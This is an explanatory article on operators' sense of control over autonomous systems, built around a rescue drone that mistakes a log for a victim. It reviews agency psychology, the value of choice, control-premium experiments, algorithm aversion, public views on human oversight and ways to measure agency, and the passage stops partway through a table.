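# Sense of control in autonomous systems: how operators keep agency over automated decisions

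## What a sense of control is, with a rescue-drone example

A sense of control is a person's experience of steering events through their own actions. Psychologists also call it the sense of agency, and they have mostly studied it in simple acts, such as pressing a key to produce a tone. It becomes an engineering concern when a machine does most of the acting. People now supervise drones, cars and fraud filters that sense, label and act by themselves, and many of these people still want to steer what happens. A designer who takes that wish seriously has to provide both the experience of control and the power to change an outcome, because a system can offer one without the other.

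Suppose a drone is searching a snowy hillside for a missing walker. It flies back and forth in parallel lines so its camera covers all the ground. Halfway along one line, the vision software labels a dark shape in the snow as a possible victim, and the drone leaves its search path to track it. The operator looks at the video and sees that the shape is a log.

That person is the operator, someone who supervises an autonomous system while it runs and may intervene. The label "possible victim" is an automated classification, a label that the system gives to something it has sensed or recorded, as when bank software marks a payment as fraud. Snow makes this kind of mistake fairly likely. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same scene and points out that a vision model can be wrong with high confidence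 when the view differs from its training pictures. So the operator may not be able to tell from the score beside the label that the label is wrong. If she accepted it without looking properly at the video, that would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

The drone in this story acted first, and the operator could only object afterwards. Engineers call this arrangement human-on-the-loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human-in-the-loop system waits for a person's decision before it acts, so the drone would have stayed on its line, sent a picture and waited for her answer before doing anything about the log. One machine can work both ways. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes drones that start tracking on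 their own once the confidence score passes a threshold, but request confirmation first if their autonomy setting is low. That setting is a level of automation, meaning how many of the steps from noticing to acting the machine performs or, when a person and a machine steer together, how much of the movement the machine controls.

In the hillside example, the operator wants the drone to continue its search. She can override the system by stopping, replacing or forbidding one of its actions. For example, she can halt the drone in mid-air, send it back to its line, or withdraw its permission to track shapes without asking. None of these overrides changes the drone's classification of the log as a victim. In the scenarios of Agrawal and colleagues, a drone broadcasts its sighting to all the other drones, and the victim's coordinates go to the rescue crew, so people may still be on their way to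 a log after a successful override. The drone may also detect the same log again on its next pass. The operator needs a reversal, which means changing the automated classification and undoing what followed from it. The other drones drop the sighting, the crew turns round, and the strip of hillside that the drone skipped goes back on the search plan. Many systems could have a good stop button but no way to make such a reversal.

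### Feeling in control and being in control

The sense of control has two parts, the feeling of agency and the judgement of agency. The feeling is immediate and unreflective, and people have it while they act. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) describes it as a background buzz that accompanies voluntary actions when people aren't thinking about them. The judgement is a person's later conclusion, informed by beliefs and context, about whether they caused an outcome. Researchers measure the judgement by asking people about it, and the feeling through indirect signs such as intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

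What people feel they caused can differ from what they judge they caused. Moore gives the example of somebody alone in a room whose action has an unexpected result. The person doesn't feel that they caused the result, but concludes that they must have, since nobody else was there. The same could easily happen to a drone operator. She orders the drone back to its line, but it doesn't turn for ten seconds, and when it does, she doesn't feel that she made it turn. She later concludes from the flight record that she did.

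Not all psychologists accept this division into feeling and judgement. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* still relies on it, but *The feeling of agency hypothesis* disputes the evidence for the feeling and sets out a rival view in which the brain controls movement largely outside awareness, without producing a distinctive experience. Researchers also use the terms differently. Pacherie (2007), in *The Sense of Control and the Sense of Agency*, treats the experience of agency as made up of several other experiences, and *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* lists the sense of control as one such component, alongside a sense of intention and a sense of having started the action. The broad usage, which treats "sense of control" and "sense of agency" as synonyms, is more practical for drone operators, because their hands are rarely on the controls and they care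 about whether the mission goes where they steer it.

The comparator model is one theory of why people can be wrong about their own control. In this model, the brain sends a command to move and uses a copy of that command to predict the resulting sensory feedback. The movement feels like one's own only if the feedback matches the prediction. The model works well for an operator moving a joystick, but much less well for one who has touched nothing for twenty minutes.

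Daniel Wegner, a Harvard psychologist, proposed instead that people infer they caused an event when a fitting thought came just before it and they see no other cause. In a lecture that the Association for Psychological Science wrote up as *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, he described an experiment in which a participant and a confederate of the experimenters moved one computer mouse together. On some trials the confederate forced the pointer to stop on a particular object. Participants who had heard the object's name 30 seconds earlier did not feel that they had intended the stop. Those who had heard it one or five seconds earlier felt more strongly that they had intended it, although the confederate had caused these stops too. By the same reasoning, an operator who thinks "turn back now" just before the drone turns back under its own program may well feel that she caused the turn.

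Moore and his co-workers combine the two theories. They propose that people draw on several sources of information about their own agency and give the most weight to the most reliable one. That would explain how people can feel in control of machines whose workings they cannot see. Hardly anyone knows what happens between tapping a key and seeing the letter appear, yet typing still feels direct. The same flexibility means that a designer can easily produce the feeling with a responsive button, even if the button does nothing.

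Actual control is the power to change an outcome, whether or not the person feels they have it. A working brake pedal gives somebody little actual control if they don't learn in time that they need to use it. In March 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed a woman, with a human operator on board as a backup. As Abraham and colleagues recount, the vision software had detected her six seconds before the crash and had labelled her an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that emergency braking was needed. Uber had not enabled emergency braking in those circumstances, because it wanted to reduce erratic driving, and it had not designed the system to alert the operator.

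Feeling and power combine into four cases.

| Feels in control? | Is in control? | Everyday example | The drone operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Switching on a lamp in one's own room | She orders the drone back to its line and it turns |
| Yes | No | Pressing a crossing button when a timer runs the lights | She presses "resume search" just as the drone resumes by its own program |
| No | Yes | Pushing the pointer on a Ouija board and crediting a spirit | The halt command works, but she assumes that the link is dead |
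| No | No | Watching the Eiffel Tower light up at its usual hour | The link really is dead, and she knows it |

Ineffective controls like the crossing button are more common than they seem. Moore cites a survey of New York crossings in which most of the buttons had no effect, and gives "close door" buttons in lifts and many office thermostats as further examples. The Eiffel Tower example comes from Wegner's lecture, where it illustrated an illusion of control. A host in Paris knew that the tower's lights came on at exactly six, and he flipped a wall switch at that moment in front of his guests.

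Wegner drew up his version of these four cases to ask whether a person *did* something, but an operator's control depends on whether she *could change* what happens. Suppose the drone searches without a fault for an hour and she never touches the console. By Wegner's measure she has done nothing, and she may feel that way too. But if she was watching and the halt command worked, she had actual control for the whole hour. Judging such a system by how often people intervene would miss this control.

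Both kinds of error hinder a real search. An operator who wrongly believes her button works has no reason to try anything else, and one who wrongly believes it doesn't work won't press it when the drone is circling a log.

### Values and requirements

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes human values as "guiding principles of what people find important in life". *Using ChatGPT to Generate Human-Value User Stories as Inspirational Triggers* adopts his definition for software. Achievement, tradition and privacy are all values in this sense, but nobody can test a drone for "privacy" as such.

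Engineers write requirements for this. The glossary of the engineers' association IEEE, cited in *Software Requirements*, defines a requirement as a condition or capability that a user needs to solve a problem or achieve an objective, or that a system must meet to satisfy a contract, standard or similar formal document. SWEBOK's *Software Requirements*, a chapter in a guide to the profession's body of knowledge, defines it more briefly as a property that something must exhibit to solve some problem. "Video from a rescue must stay private" is a loose requirement that clearly reflects the value of privacy.

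Often the value behind a feature is harder to see, and developers can then lose track of why anyone wanted the feature. Marczak-Czajka and Cleland-Huang asked people to write their wishes in a fixed pattern that includes a role, a value, a function and a benefit. They added the value to the standard pattern because the intent behind a feature is otherwise hard to infer. For the log, a wish might read: a drone pilot, who values a sense of control, wants to cancel a false sighting with one command so that every drone goes back to searching. A tester can check this by sending the command and counting the drones that go back.

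### DroneResponse and its survey of values

The log is invented, but it closely follows a real system. DroneResponse, a research project at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, sends out several small drones together on emergency missions. Jane Cleland-Huang, a professor of computer science, has led it since 2016. In the university's *Fighting for Intelligent Solutions that Save Lives*, she explains that "semi-autonomous" means the drones can detect people in the water, plan their own routes and coordinate joint tasks, so nobody has to plan every action for them.

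Each drone senses its surroundings with a camera, GPS and LiDAR (a laser range sensor), and runs vision software on board. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) describes an internal model that links what the drone detects to how it flies. The model records the drone's current state, such as searching or tracking, and specifies the conditions for switching to another. A wrong label triggered one of these switches, the detour to the log.

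Agrawal and colleagues describe a typical river mission. Firefighters mark the stretch of water, and the drones take off and search it. When one drone detects a person with enough confidence, it raises an alert and switches to tracking. A "drone commander" then looks at the pictures, confirms the find and tells the incident commander, who sends the boat. The drone commander also checks that the tracking drone has enough battery and recalls the others. The team developed its missions with outside partners, including the South Bend firefighters and the US Navy, which was interested in finding sailors overboard.

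The project has continued since then. Cleland-Huang and Scheirer's April 2025 poster, *Interactive Human-Drone Partnerships in Emergency Response Scenarios*, shows plug-in computing units that fit different makes of drone, a person guiding a drone by gestures, and a vision model the team trained to find a seven-foot plane lost in a cornfield.

*Accountable Design for Individual, Societal, and Regulated Values in the UAV Domain* (Marczak-Czajka, Nabrzyski and Cleland-Huang) describes a survey that the project sent to 20 people in 2023, of whom 17 answered. Respondents read a short description of DroneResponse and two sample requirements, chose a role, and then answered two open questions about which values they thought important for the system and what concerns they had about its use. One researcher grouped the answers and discussed the result with a second. They identified 11 values: trust,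 privacy, safety, transparency, efficiency, accuracy and fairness, common good, security, fair treatment, comfort of life, and sense of control. The paper then scores design options against these values.

Sense of control mattered particularly to the drone pilots. They wanted to "seamlessly deactivate" the automatic controls and fly the drone by hand when needed. On the related theme of trust, one respondent doubted that such drones could work reliably and safely without an operator for each. US aviation rules forbid one person to fly more than one drone at a time, and DroneResponse operates under a waiver.

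A specifier can't take a great deal from this. Seventeen people is a small sample, and all of them came from the project's own network of developers, pilots and business associates. The paper lists seven certified pilots and three mountaineers among them but no firefighters, who are the people most likely to use the console. It doesn't give the number of respondents behind each value, so readers can't rank the 11 values. Privacy came up frequently, but this may be partly because one of the sample requirements shown to respondents concerned keeping rescue video private.

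Marczak-Czajka and colleagues also did not base their questions on a theory of values, and they accept that they would probably have found different values if they had. Schwartz's ten categories, for instance, do not include "sense of control", so the pilots' wish for it might have gone under self-direction or power. The survey is adequate for the researchers' purpose, which was only to find examples to design with. It shows that some pilots brought up control in response to an open question, without a checklist that named it.

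The pilots asked for a switch that works, which is actual control, but the researchers categorized this as a sense of control, which is an experience. A good manual mode would probably give pilots both. However, a team that wrote requirements from the label alone could add a reassuring display that improves the pilots' ratings without making them any more able to take over the drone.

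## Why operators value control, and how much weight to give it

The pilots in the DroneResponse survey wanted to be able to switch off the automation and fly by hand, but they didn't explain why. Their reason affects how much speed or money is worth giving up for an override. If they only want the search to succeed, a good enough drone would make the override pointless, but if they also value control for other reasons, it might still be worth keeping even on a perfect drone.

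T. M. Scanlon, a moral philosopher at Harvard, distinguished several reasons for valuing choice in *The Significance of Choice*, lectures published in 1988. He begins with the idea that it is often good for a person when what happens depends on how they respond to a set of alternatives. In his main example, he usually orders his own food at a restaurant because he is then more likely to get something he likes. He calls this the instrumental value of choice. This value is conditional because it depends on his state when he orders, and he may be drunk or too eager to show off his French. It is also relative because someone else might choose better, such as a well-travelled friend ordering for him in an exotic restaurant.

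The operator's power to cancel the log sighting has instrumental value in the same way. She can see from the video that the shape is a log, so the search goes better if her judgement counts. This holds only if she looks at the video in time, is awake enough to interpret it, and is still better than the software at telling logs from people. As the software improves, her veto becomes less useful for finding the walker.

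Choice can also have what Scanlon calls demonstrative value. He wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would choose better, because the present then shows his memory, his attention and his feelings for her. In a later essay, *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), he calls this "representational" value. A search leader who has walked a hillside for twenty years may want the flight plan to reflect what she knows about it, even if the drone's own plan is about as good.

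Having a choice can have negative value, so designers who assume that operators always want more control will miss some cases. Scanlon would rather not decide whether a job goes to his friend or to a stranger, because people would take the result as a verdict on the two of them. He also thinks the mother in *Sophie's Choice*, whom a guard forces to choose which of her children will live, would have been better off if the guard had chosen. An operator who sees two possible victims on her screen, and whose drone has battery for only one flight, is in a milder version of the mother's position. She may well prefer a rule, agreed beforehand, that sends the drone to the nearer victim.

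Scanlon's remaining category is symbolic value. When people normally make a certain kind of decision for themselves, someone who isn't allowed to make it seems less than competent, to others or to themselves. He gives the example of teenagers whose mothers insist on choosing their clothes. A certified pilot whose console has no manual mode could feel similarly. *The concise argument*, a journal editorial on choice in healthcare, reports a version of this idea from Tom Walker, who argues that being offered an option has value whether or not the person takes it. On this view, an override has value to the operator even if she never uses it.

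Scanlon uses the list, which he doesn't claim is complete or free of overlap, to work out when a law may limit people's choices for their own good. Such a law is likely to seem justified when the wrong choice leads to very serious loss, when the circumstances make people's own choices a poor protection against that loss, when they give up little demonstrative value, and when the mistake is so common that the law doesn't brand any group as inferior. Preventing a pilot from flying a drone into a power line at night would meet all four conditions, but preventing the pilot from cancelling a false sighting would not, because the pilot with the video is often the best protection against that mistake. The comparison is loose, since a bad command in a rescue mostly hurts people other than the pilot, which makes some limits easier to justify.

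### What people pay to keep control

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether people value control for itself. Someone who refuses to delegate may simply think she will do a better job. Economists have therefore designed experiments that separate the two motives and put a monetary value on the desire for control itself.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) gave a "principal" the right to make a decision about a project. She could keep that right or delegate it to an "agent", and she stated the lowest effort from the agent at which she would delegate. Her answer identified two prospects, one with control and one without, that she treated as equally good. The experimenters later showed her the same chances and payoffs as plain lotteries, in which nobody decided anything. If control had no value of its own, she should have valued the two lotteries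 equally. On average, principals valued the lottery that matched delegation about 17 percent more highly, so they had been demanding compensation for giving up the decision. Other economists repeated the design in France and Japan and found that neither a wish for power over others nor a wish for independence from them explained the effect.

A simpler design measures how much people will pay to have their earnings depend on themselves. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on their own estimates of the odds, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of the decisions if they had cared only about money. They did so in 64.9 percent, and the average participant was willing to sacrifice 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings from the bets.

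In the 2012 working paper from the same project, participants looked at each question from their own quiz and their partner's for 15 seconds and estimated the chance of a correct answer, not yet knowing that they would be betting. They then chose ten times between two bets, each worth $20, seeing only the two estimates they had given earlier. Participants who bet on themselves despite a lower estimate knowingly gave up expected winnings to do so.

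In this version, participants bet on themselves in 59.9 percent of choices, against a prediction of 56.3. That gap is less than half as large as the published one, so the exact size of the premium is unreliable, and the pattern of choices is more informative. When the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8 percent of the time, against a prediction of 53.8. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, they almost always took the better bet. Of the 69 participants who followed a consistent rule, 18 were clearly willing to pay for control, six were willing to pay to avoid it, and the other 45 had a premium of zero under the stricter of the two methods of calculation. Accurate estimates would have led people to bet on themselves half the time, and overconfidence, rather than the value they placed on control, accounted for about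 two thirds of the excess.

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) found that people knowingly give up money to keep control. Participants had all the information they needed to earn the most money, but still paid to control their own payoff, both when they stood to gain and when they stood to lose.

Participants in these experiments could decide for themselves or leave the outcome to another person or a plain gamble. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, December 2025) added an AI agent. It reports two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which each participant was asked separately about delegating to an AI and to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI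 than to the human. The paper concludes that reluctance to use algorithms may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions. If this is right, a manufacturer can't win over reluctant operators just by proving that its drone is reliable.

These percentages don't transfer directly to a rescue. The participants in the quiz experiment, mostly students, were risking a few dollars of their own money, whereas a drone operator who insists on deciding for herself may be risking somebody else's life. I expect the direction of the pattern to carry over better than the percentages. Operators will probably give up decisions that the machine makes far better than they do, and keep those they think they make about as well.

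### Control and stress

Scanlon's examples mostly concern what a choice brings about or expresses. People may also want control because they feel worse without it, and a classic experiment suggests that merely believing they have it can help. James Geer, Gerald Davison and Robert Gatchel (1970), in *Reduction of stress in humans through nonveridical perceived control of aversive stimulation*, gave 40 students a series of painful six-second electric shocks during a reaction-time task. They then told half of the students that quick reactions would shorten the shocks, and the other half only that the shocks would be shorter. Everyone then received three-second shocks, however quickly they reacted. The students who believed they were in control showed less arousal, as measured by skin conductance.

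Both groups got the same shocks, so the belief itself must have made the difference. But the experiment lasted only one session, and the students had nothing to supervise. It gives a reason to care about how much control operators feel they have, though it can't show that calmer operators run better searches.

### Adjusting a machine and correcting it

People are also more willing to use a machine they know is imperfect if they have a little control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to make 20 forecasts for money and offered them a statistical model. In two of the studies, participants predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In another, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Some participants had to use the model's forecasts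 unchanged or not at all, while others could adjust them within limits.

| Study | Participants | Chose the model when they couldn't change it | Chose the model when they could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory | 288 | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (any 10 of the 20 forecasts) |
| Airline passengers, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (each forecast by up to 5 ranks); 77% (any 10 of the 20 forecasts) |
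| Test scores, online | 816 | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |

The bottom row is surprising because permission to move a forecast by two percentiles attracted about as many people as permission to move it by ten, although two percentiles can do little to correct a model that misses by 17.5. People with the two-percentile limit moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average.

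In a fourth study, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, then learned how accurate they had been. Those who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process. Only those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged became significantly less satisfied and less confident after the feedback, although their forecasts had been slightly more accurate. Having some control also apparently made people more willing to give it up later. When everyone chose a method for ten more forecasts, 30 percent of those who had been able to adjust the model let it work alone, compared with 12 percent of those who hadn't.

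This is good news for forecasting. In the second round, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles missed by 17.9 on average, about the same as people who used the model alone, while those who relied on their own judgment missed by 24.5. But drone operators often have information the machine lacks, and larger corrections may then be useful. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments improved the forecasts and their small ones didn't. Drone operators also can't slightly adjust a "possible victim" sighting; they can only cancel it or let it stand.

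If people accept a system just as readily with a fifth of the freedom to change it, their acceptance is almost no evidence of how much control they actually have. This is a reason for caution when judging a sense of control, although the study didn't measure one.

Correcting a machine's mistakes is a chore, unlike adjusting a forecast, which is optional and rather pleasant. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested how making corrections affects people's opinion of the machine. In the first of three experiments, released in July 2026, 107 people checked 90 images in which a supposed AI had drawn boxes around human faces. Everyone marked whether each result was right, and half also had to fix the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told some participants that the system was learning from their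 answers, but its accuracy stayed at 80 percent throughout.

People who repaired boxes judged the system's change more negatively than people who only marked answers. Participants overall rated it less accurate by the last round than after the first. Believing that the system was learning from them made no difference. Honeycutt and colleagues write in their abstract that giving feedback lowered trust, but in this experiment they found no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy. They did find both effects in an earlier study.

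The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants corrected its answers, and some also edited its list of the five words that mattered most. Neither kind of feedback significantly affected trust or perceived accuracy. This time participants thought the program was improving, although its accuracy was again constant. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people resent fixing plain errors but don't mind shaping a system to fit their own view, as when they edit a word list that has no single correct version. They acknowledge that they didn't vary this directly. The text program also explained its answers, which could account for the difference just as well.

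When a drone labels a log as a person, the label is plainly wrong, so reversing it is more like redrawing boxes than editing a word list. An operator who makes twenty reversals in an afternoon may come to think less of the software than it deserves, or she may just notice how bad it is. Either way, how much operators like the system would be a poor test of whether reversal works. They need to be able to reverse labels whether or not they enjoy it, because a wrong label can send a rescue crew towards a log.

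### The case for a feeling without the power

If believing they have control calms people, and a tiny amount of control is enough to win them over, a designer might wonder whether the control has to be real. The argument for a harmless dummy button goes roughly as follows. A sense of control reduces people's stress and makes them more satisfied, even when it is false. Real control is sometimes impossible to provide, and people sometimes use it to make things worse. So when people lack real control, it is better to give them the feeling of it than to give them nothing.

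There is decent evidence that a false sense of control is easy to produce. Psychologist Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975) describes a lottery in which office workers bought one-dollar tickets. Some picked their own ticket, and others were handed one. When the seller later asked what they would sell it for, those who had picked wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although picking a ticket did not improve its chances of winning.

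Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues borrowed Langer's title for *The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings* (2018). They gave people a social media feed with settings that were supposed to change what it showed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. This is more direct evidence for the effect of dummy buttons than Langer's lottery study, because it tested software and found that fake controls made people more satisfied.

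But the same study also contains the best evidence against the button. When the feed didn't show what people expected, they often blamed themselves for setting something wrongly, even when the settings worked at random. With a social media feed, this is a small injustice. An operator who presses a dummy "halt" button and then watches the drone hit someone would have a false belief about her part in the injury, and others might blame her too.

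Scanlon's later essay helps to explain what is wrong with this. He imagines that his gym is closing. It warns members that it will give away anything left in the lockers after 1 April. He means to collect his shoes, but forgets and loses them. Although he never decided to give them up, he can't reasonably complain, because he had the choice. Scanlon puts the most weight on what other people did to make the outcome depend on him, under suitable conditions. But the operator with the dummy button feels responsible for an outcome that the designers never let her affect.

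A defender of the button can reply that it still reduces stress. Suppose the radio link is dead and the operator can't control the drone for thirty seconds. She will suffer less if she thinks her commands are getting through, and the drone will behave the same whatever she believes. The students who received electric shocks were in the same position, and believing they had control seems to have helped them somewhat.

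The reply is right about the students, who had no other way to make the shocks shorter. An operator nearly always has something else to try. She can call the crew on the hillside, warn the other pilots or send a second drone to look, but she will do so only if she knows the halt command has failed. Her stress is unpleasant but useful, and the dummy button removes it when she most needs it. The relief may also be short-lived. If she learns the button is a dummy, she will have reason to doubt every other button on the console, including the ones that work.

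The pricing experiments are also evidence against the dummy button. Owens and colleagues distinguish the control premium from Langer's illusion. The illusion is a mistaken belief about the odds, while the premium is a preference for control that people act on even when they can see the odds. Their participants paid for a bet that did depend on their own answer. A dummy button would give operators the mistaken belief instead of the control they want. It also has no instrumental value and can't make the flight plan reflect anyone's knowledge of the hill. A pilot who learns that her employer gave her a fake control is unlikely to feel that it respects her competence.

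So the calming effect is a good reason to make a working control feel like it works, for instance by having it respond at once, but not to install a control that doesn't work. It might justify a non-working control for a lift or a music playlist, where nobody relies on the person using it.

### How much the public wants a human in charge

The public also has a stake in how much control people keep over automated decisions. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and another 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and weighted both samples to represent the Swiss population. Respondents chose the best way to make each of seven kinds of decision, including spotting fake news, setting insurance premiums, diagnosing patients and releasing prisoners.

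| Who should decide? | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, a human always checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Human only | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Most people in both years wanted some mixture of human and machine, and more of them wanted the human to make the decision than to check the machine's. The share who wanted no AI at all rose by about seven points. The timing suggests that the arrival of ChatGPT contributed to this rise, but two surveys 17 months apart can't prove it. These answers are more than three years old, and people have since had far more experience with far better AI, which could have moved opinion in either direction.

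Even the respondents who would let the AI decide chose an option in which a human checks *every* decision, which is stricter than human-on-the-loop as drone teams practise it. They were also answering mainly as people whom such decisions might affect. They don't operate the system and have no feeling of agency to protect, so they would gain nothing from a system that merely makes its operator feel in charge.

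Their demands depended heavily on the stakes. For decisions such as hiring, diagnosis and releasing prisoners, about 40 percent of the 2023 respondents wanted only humans involved. Baumann and colleagues found that only about 3 percent would accept AI without human oversight in deciding whether to stop a patient's therapy. The survey didn't ask about rescue drones, but letting a drone choose which sighting to abandon is probably closer to letting AI stop therapy than to letting it set an insurance premium.

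## How to measure an operator's sense of control

To find out whether a change to the halt command on its console makes operators feel more in control, the rescue team can ask them for ratings, which measure the judgement of agency. It can also measure intentional binding from operators' estimates of very short time intervals. Psychologists introduced this second method to measure the feeling of agency, but they now disagree about whether it does. Neither method shows whether the halt command works, so the team needs to test that separately.

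The choice of method depends partly on how fast the system responds. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, favour intentional binding for exchanges that take less than a second, such as a key press and the beep that follows. They describe an experiment where people showed more binding when they tapped their own arm to produce a beep than when they pressed a key. But they warn that the method may not suit much slower tasks. If a drone takes ten seconds to turn, binding could at best measure the operator's sense of control over the console's confirmation beep. Only ratings can measure it for the turn itself or for an hour of searching.

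### Ratings

The simplest rating covers a single event. In *Intentional Binding*, Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023) had people press a key that changed a symbol's colour, then asked, "How much did you feel responsible for the yellow color change?" People answered by marking a line from "not at all" to "a lot", and the computer converted the mark to a percentage. For the drone, the question might be "How much did you cause the drone to go back to its line?"

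The best-known longer questionnaire, *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017), measures a person's sense of agency in general, not their sense of control over a particular system. People rate 13 statements, such as "I am in full control of what I do" and "The outcomes of my actions generally surprise me", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements form two subscales, one for feeling in control and one for feeling helpless. People's scores were fairly stable over two months, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.74. This stability is useful for measuring general beliefs, but it makes the scale a poor way to detect the effect of a new halt button.

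Language also limits the scale's use, because Tapal and colleagues tested it in Hebrew and advised against using it in English before someone had validated a translation. Validated versions exist in German (Bart, Wenke and Rieger, 2023, *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale*) and Turkish (Çakmak, Uygun and colleagues, 2026, *A Turkish translation and validation of the Sense of Agency Scale (SoAS-TR)*).

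A team can adapt the scale to one machine. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) turned it into six five-point questions about household robots and averaged the answers for each robot. The six answers agreed well (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was 0.85). However, the 21 participants only read about the robots and watched a video, so they rated the control they expected to have. The invented statements below cover the same six topics for a drone console, and a team would need to test them before use.

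| Topic | Statement, rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) |
|---|---|
| Control | I was in control of where the drone went. |
| Intention | The drone did what I meant it to do. |
| Predictability | I could tell what the drone would do after each command. |
| Free will | I was free to use the drone in my own way. |
| Decisions | I decided whether and when the drone changed course. |
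| Responsibility | I am responsible for how this search went. |

All six are worded positively because feeling in control and feeling helpless were only moderately related in Tapal and colleagues' data (a correlation of -0.39). A low score for one therefore doesn't imply a high score for the other. A team that also wants to measure helplessness could add "The drone did things that I could do nothing about" and report the answers separately.

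Ratings have weaknesses. People may give the answer they think the experimenter wants, and having to reflect may change the experience, as *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* points out. People can also confuse control with success. An operator whose drone finds the walker may believe she steered it there when it was following its own program. Ratings can be high even when people have no control, as with the social media settings that pleased people but did not work.

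### The Libet clock and interval estimation

The original way to measure intentional binding uses a small clock on a screen, adapted from the work of the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet. Its hand goes round once every 2,560 milliseconds in the version that *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes. The participant watches the hand and reports where it was when something happened. There are four kinds of trial:

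1. She presses a key whenever she likes, nothing follows, and she reports the time of the press.
2. She hears a tone without pressing anything and reports the time of the tone.
3. She presses the key, a tone follows about 250 milliseconds later, and she reports the time of the press.
4. She does the same again but reports the time of the tone.

Trials with only a press or only a tone show how accurately the operator normally judges the time of each. Suppose she reports a lone press 10 milliseconds too early on average, but a press followed by a tone 15 milliseconds too late. Her reported time for the press has shifted 25 milliseconds towards the tone, which psychologists call action binding. If she reports a lone tone 5 milliseconds too late and a tone after a press 40 milliseconds too early, her reported time for the tone has shifted 45 milliseconds towards the press, which is called outcome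 binding. Some researchers add the two shifts, which here gives 70 milliseconds.

An operator can't easily watch a clock and a video feed together, so in interval estimation she instead judges the time between her action and its result. She first practises on intervals of known length. Then she presses a key, hears a beep after a short delay that varies from trial to trial, and enters her estimate of the delay in milliseconds. In a baseline condition, she estimates the same delays without having acted, for instance between two beeps. Binding is the baseline estimate minus the estimate for her own presses.

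The subtraction matters because people misjudge short gaps for many reasons. Here is an invented comparison of two consoles:

| Average, in milliseconds | Console A | Console B |
|---|---|---|
| True delay | 450 | 450 |
| Estimate after the operator's own press | 380 | 360 |
| Estimate in the baseline | 410 | 375 |
| Binding (baseline minus own press) | 30 | 15 |

The operator's binding score is 30 milliseconds on console A and 15 on console B, so the comparison favours console A by 15 milliseconds. Her own presses alone would favour console B, where she underestimates the delay by 90 milliseconds instead of 70. But she also gives shorter estimates on console B when she hasn't acted, perhaps because its beep is sharper, and the binding score corrects for this.

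Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, insist on testing this difference of differences. They re-examined two experiments that had suggested people feel less agency over distant effects, which would be a concern for remote drone operators. Neither experiment had tested the difference directly, and when they did so, the evidence was inconclusive.

A team also can't compare a clock result with one from interval estimation. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, cite a finding that people's scores on the two are uncorrelated.

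### Instructing a computer that then acts

Most of these experiments concern people who cause an effect directly, whereas a supervisor instructs a machine, which then produces the effect. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, October 2026) reports two online experiments on this second arrangement.

In the first, 36 people pressed a key, which caused a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved that way. In half of the 120 rounds, people chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other half, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Each round, they estimated the length of one of the three gaps between these events. After a correction for each gap's true length, their estimates were too short between the key press and the beep, showed no clear error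 between the beep and the voice, and were too long between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to the estimates.

Didion and colleagues thought this task was too artificial, because the beep came between the instruction and the computer's response, and participants didn't care where the square went. So in the second experiment, 50 people steered a ghost left or right to win or lose points, and the voice answered the key press directly. After 18 rounds, participants also rated from 0 to 4 to what extent they had caused the ghost to move.

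| | Computer's spoken response | Ghost's movement |
|---|---|---|
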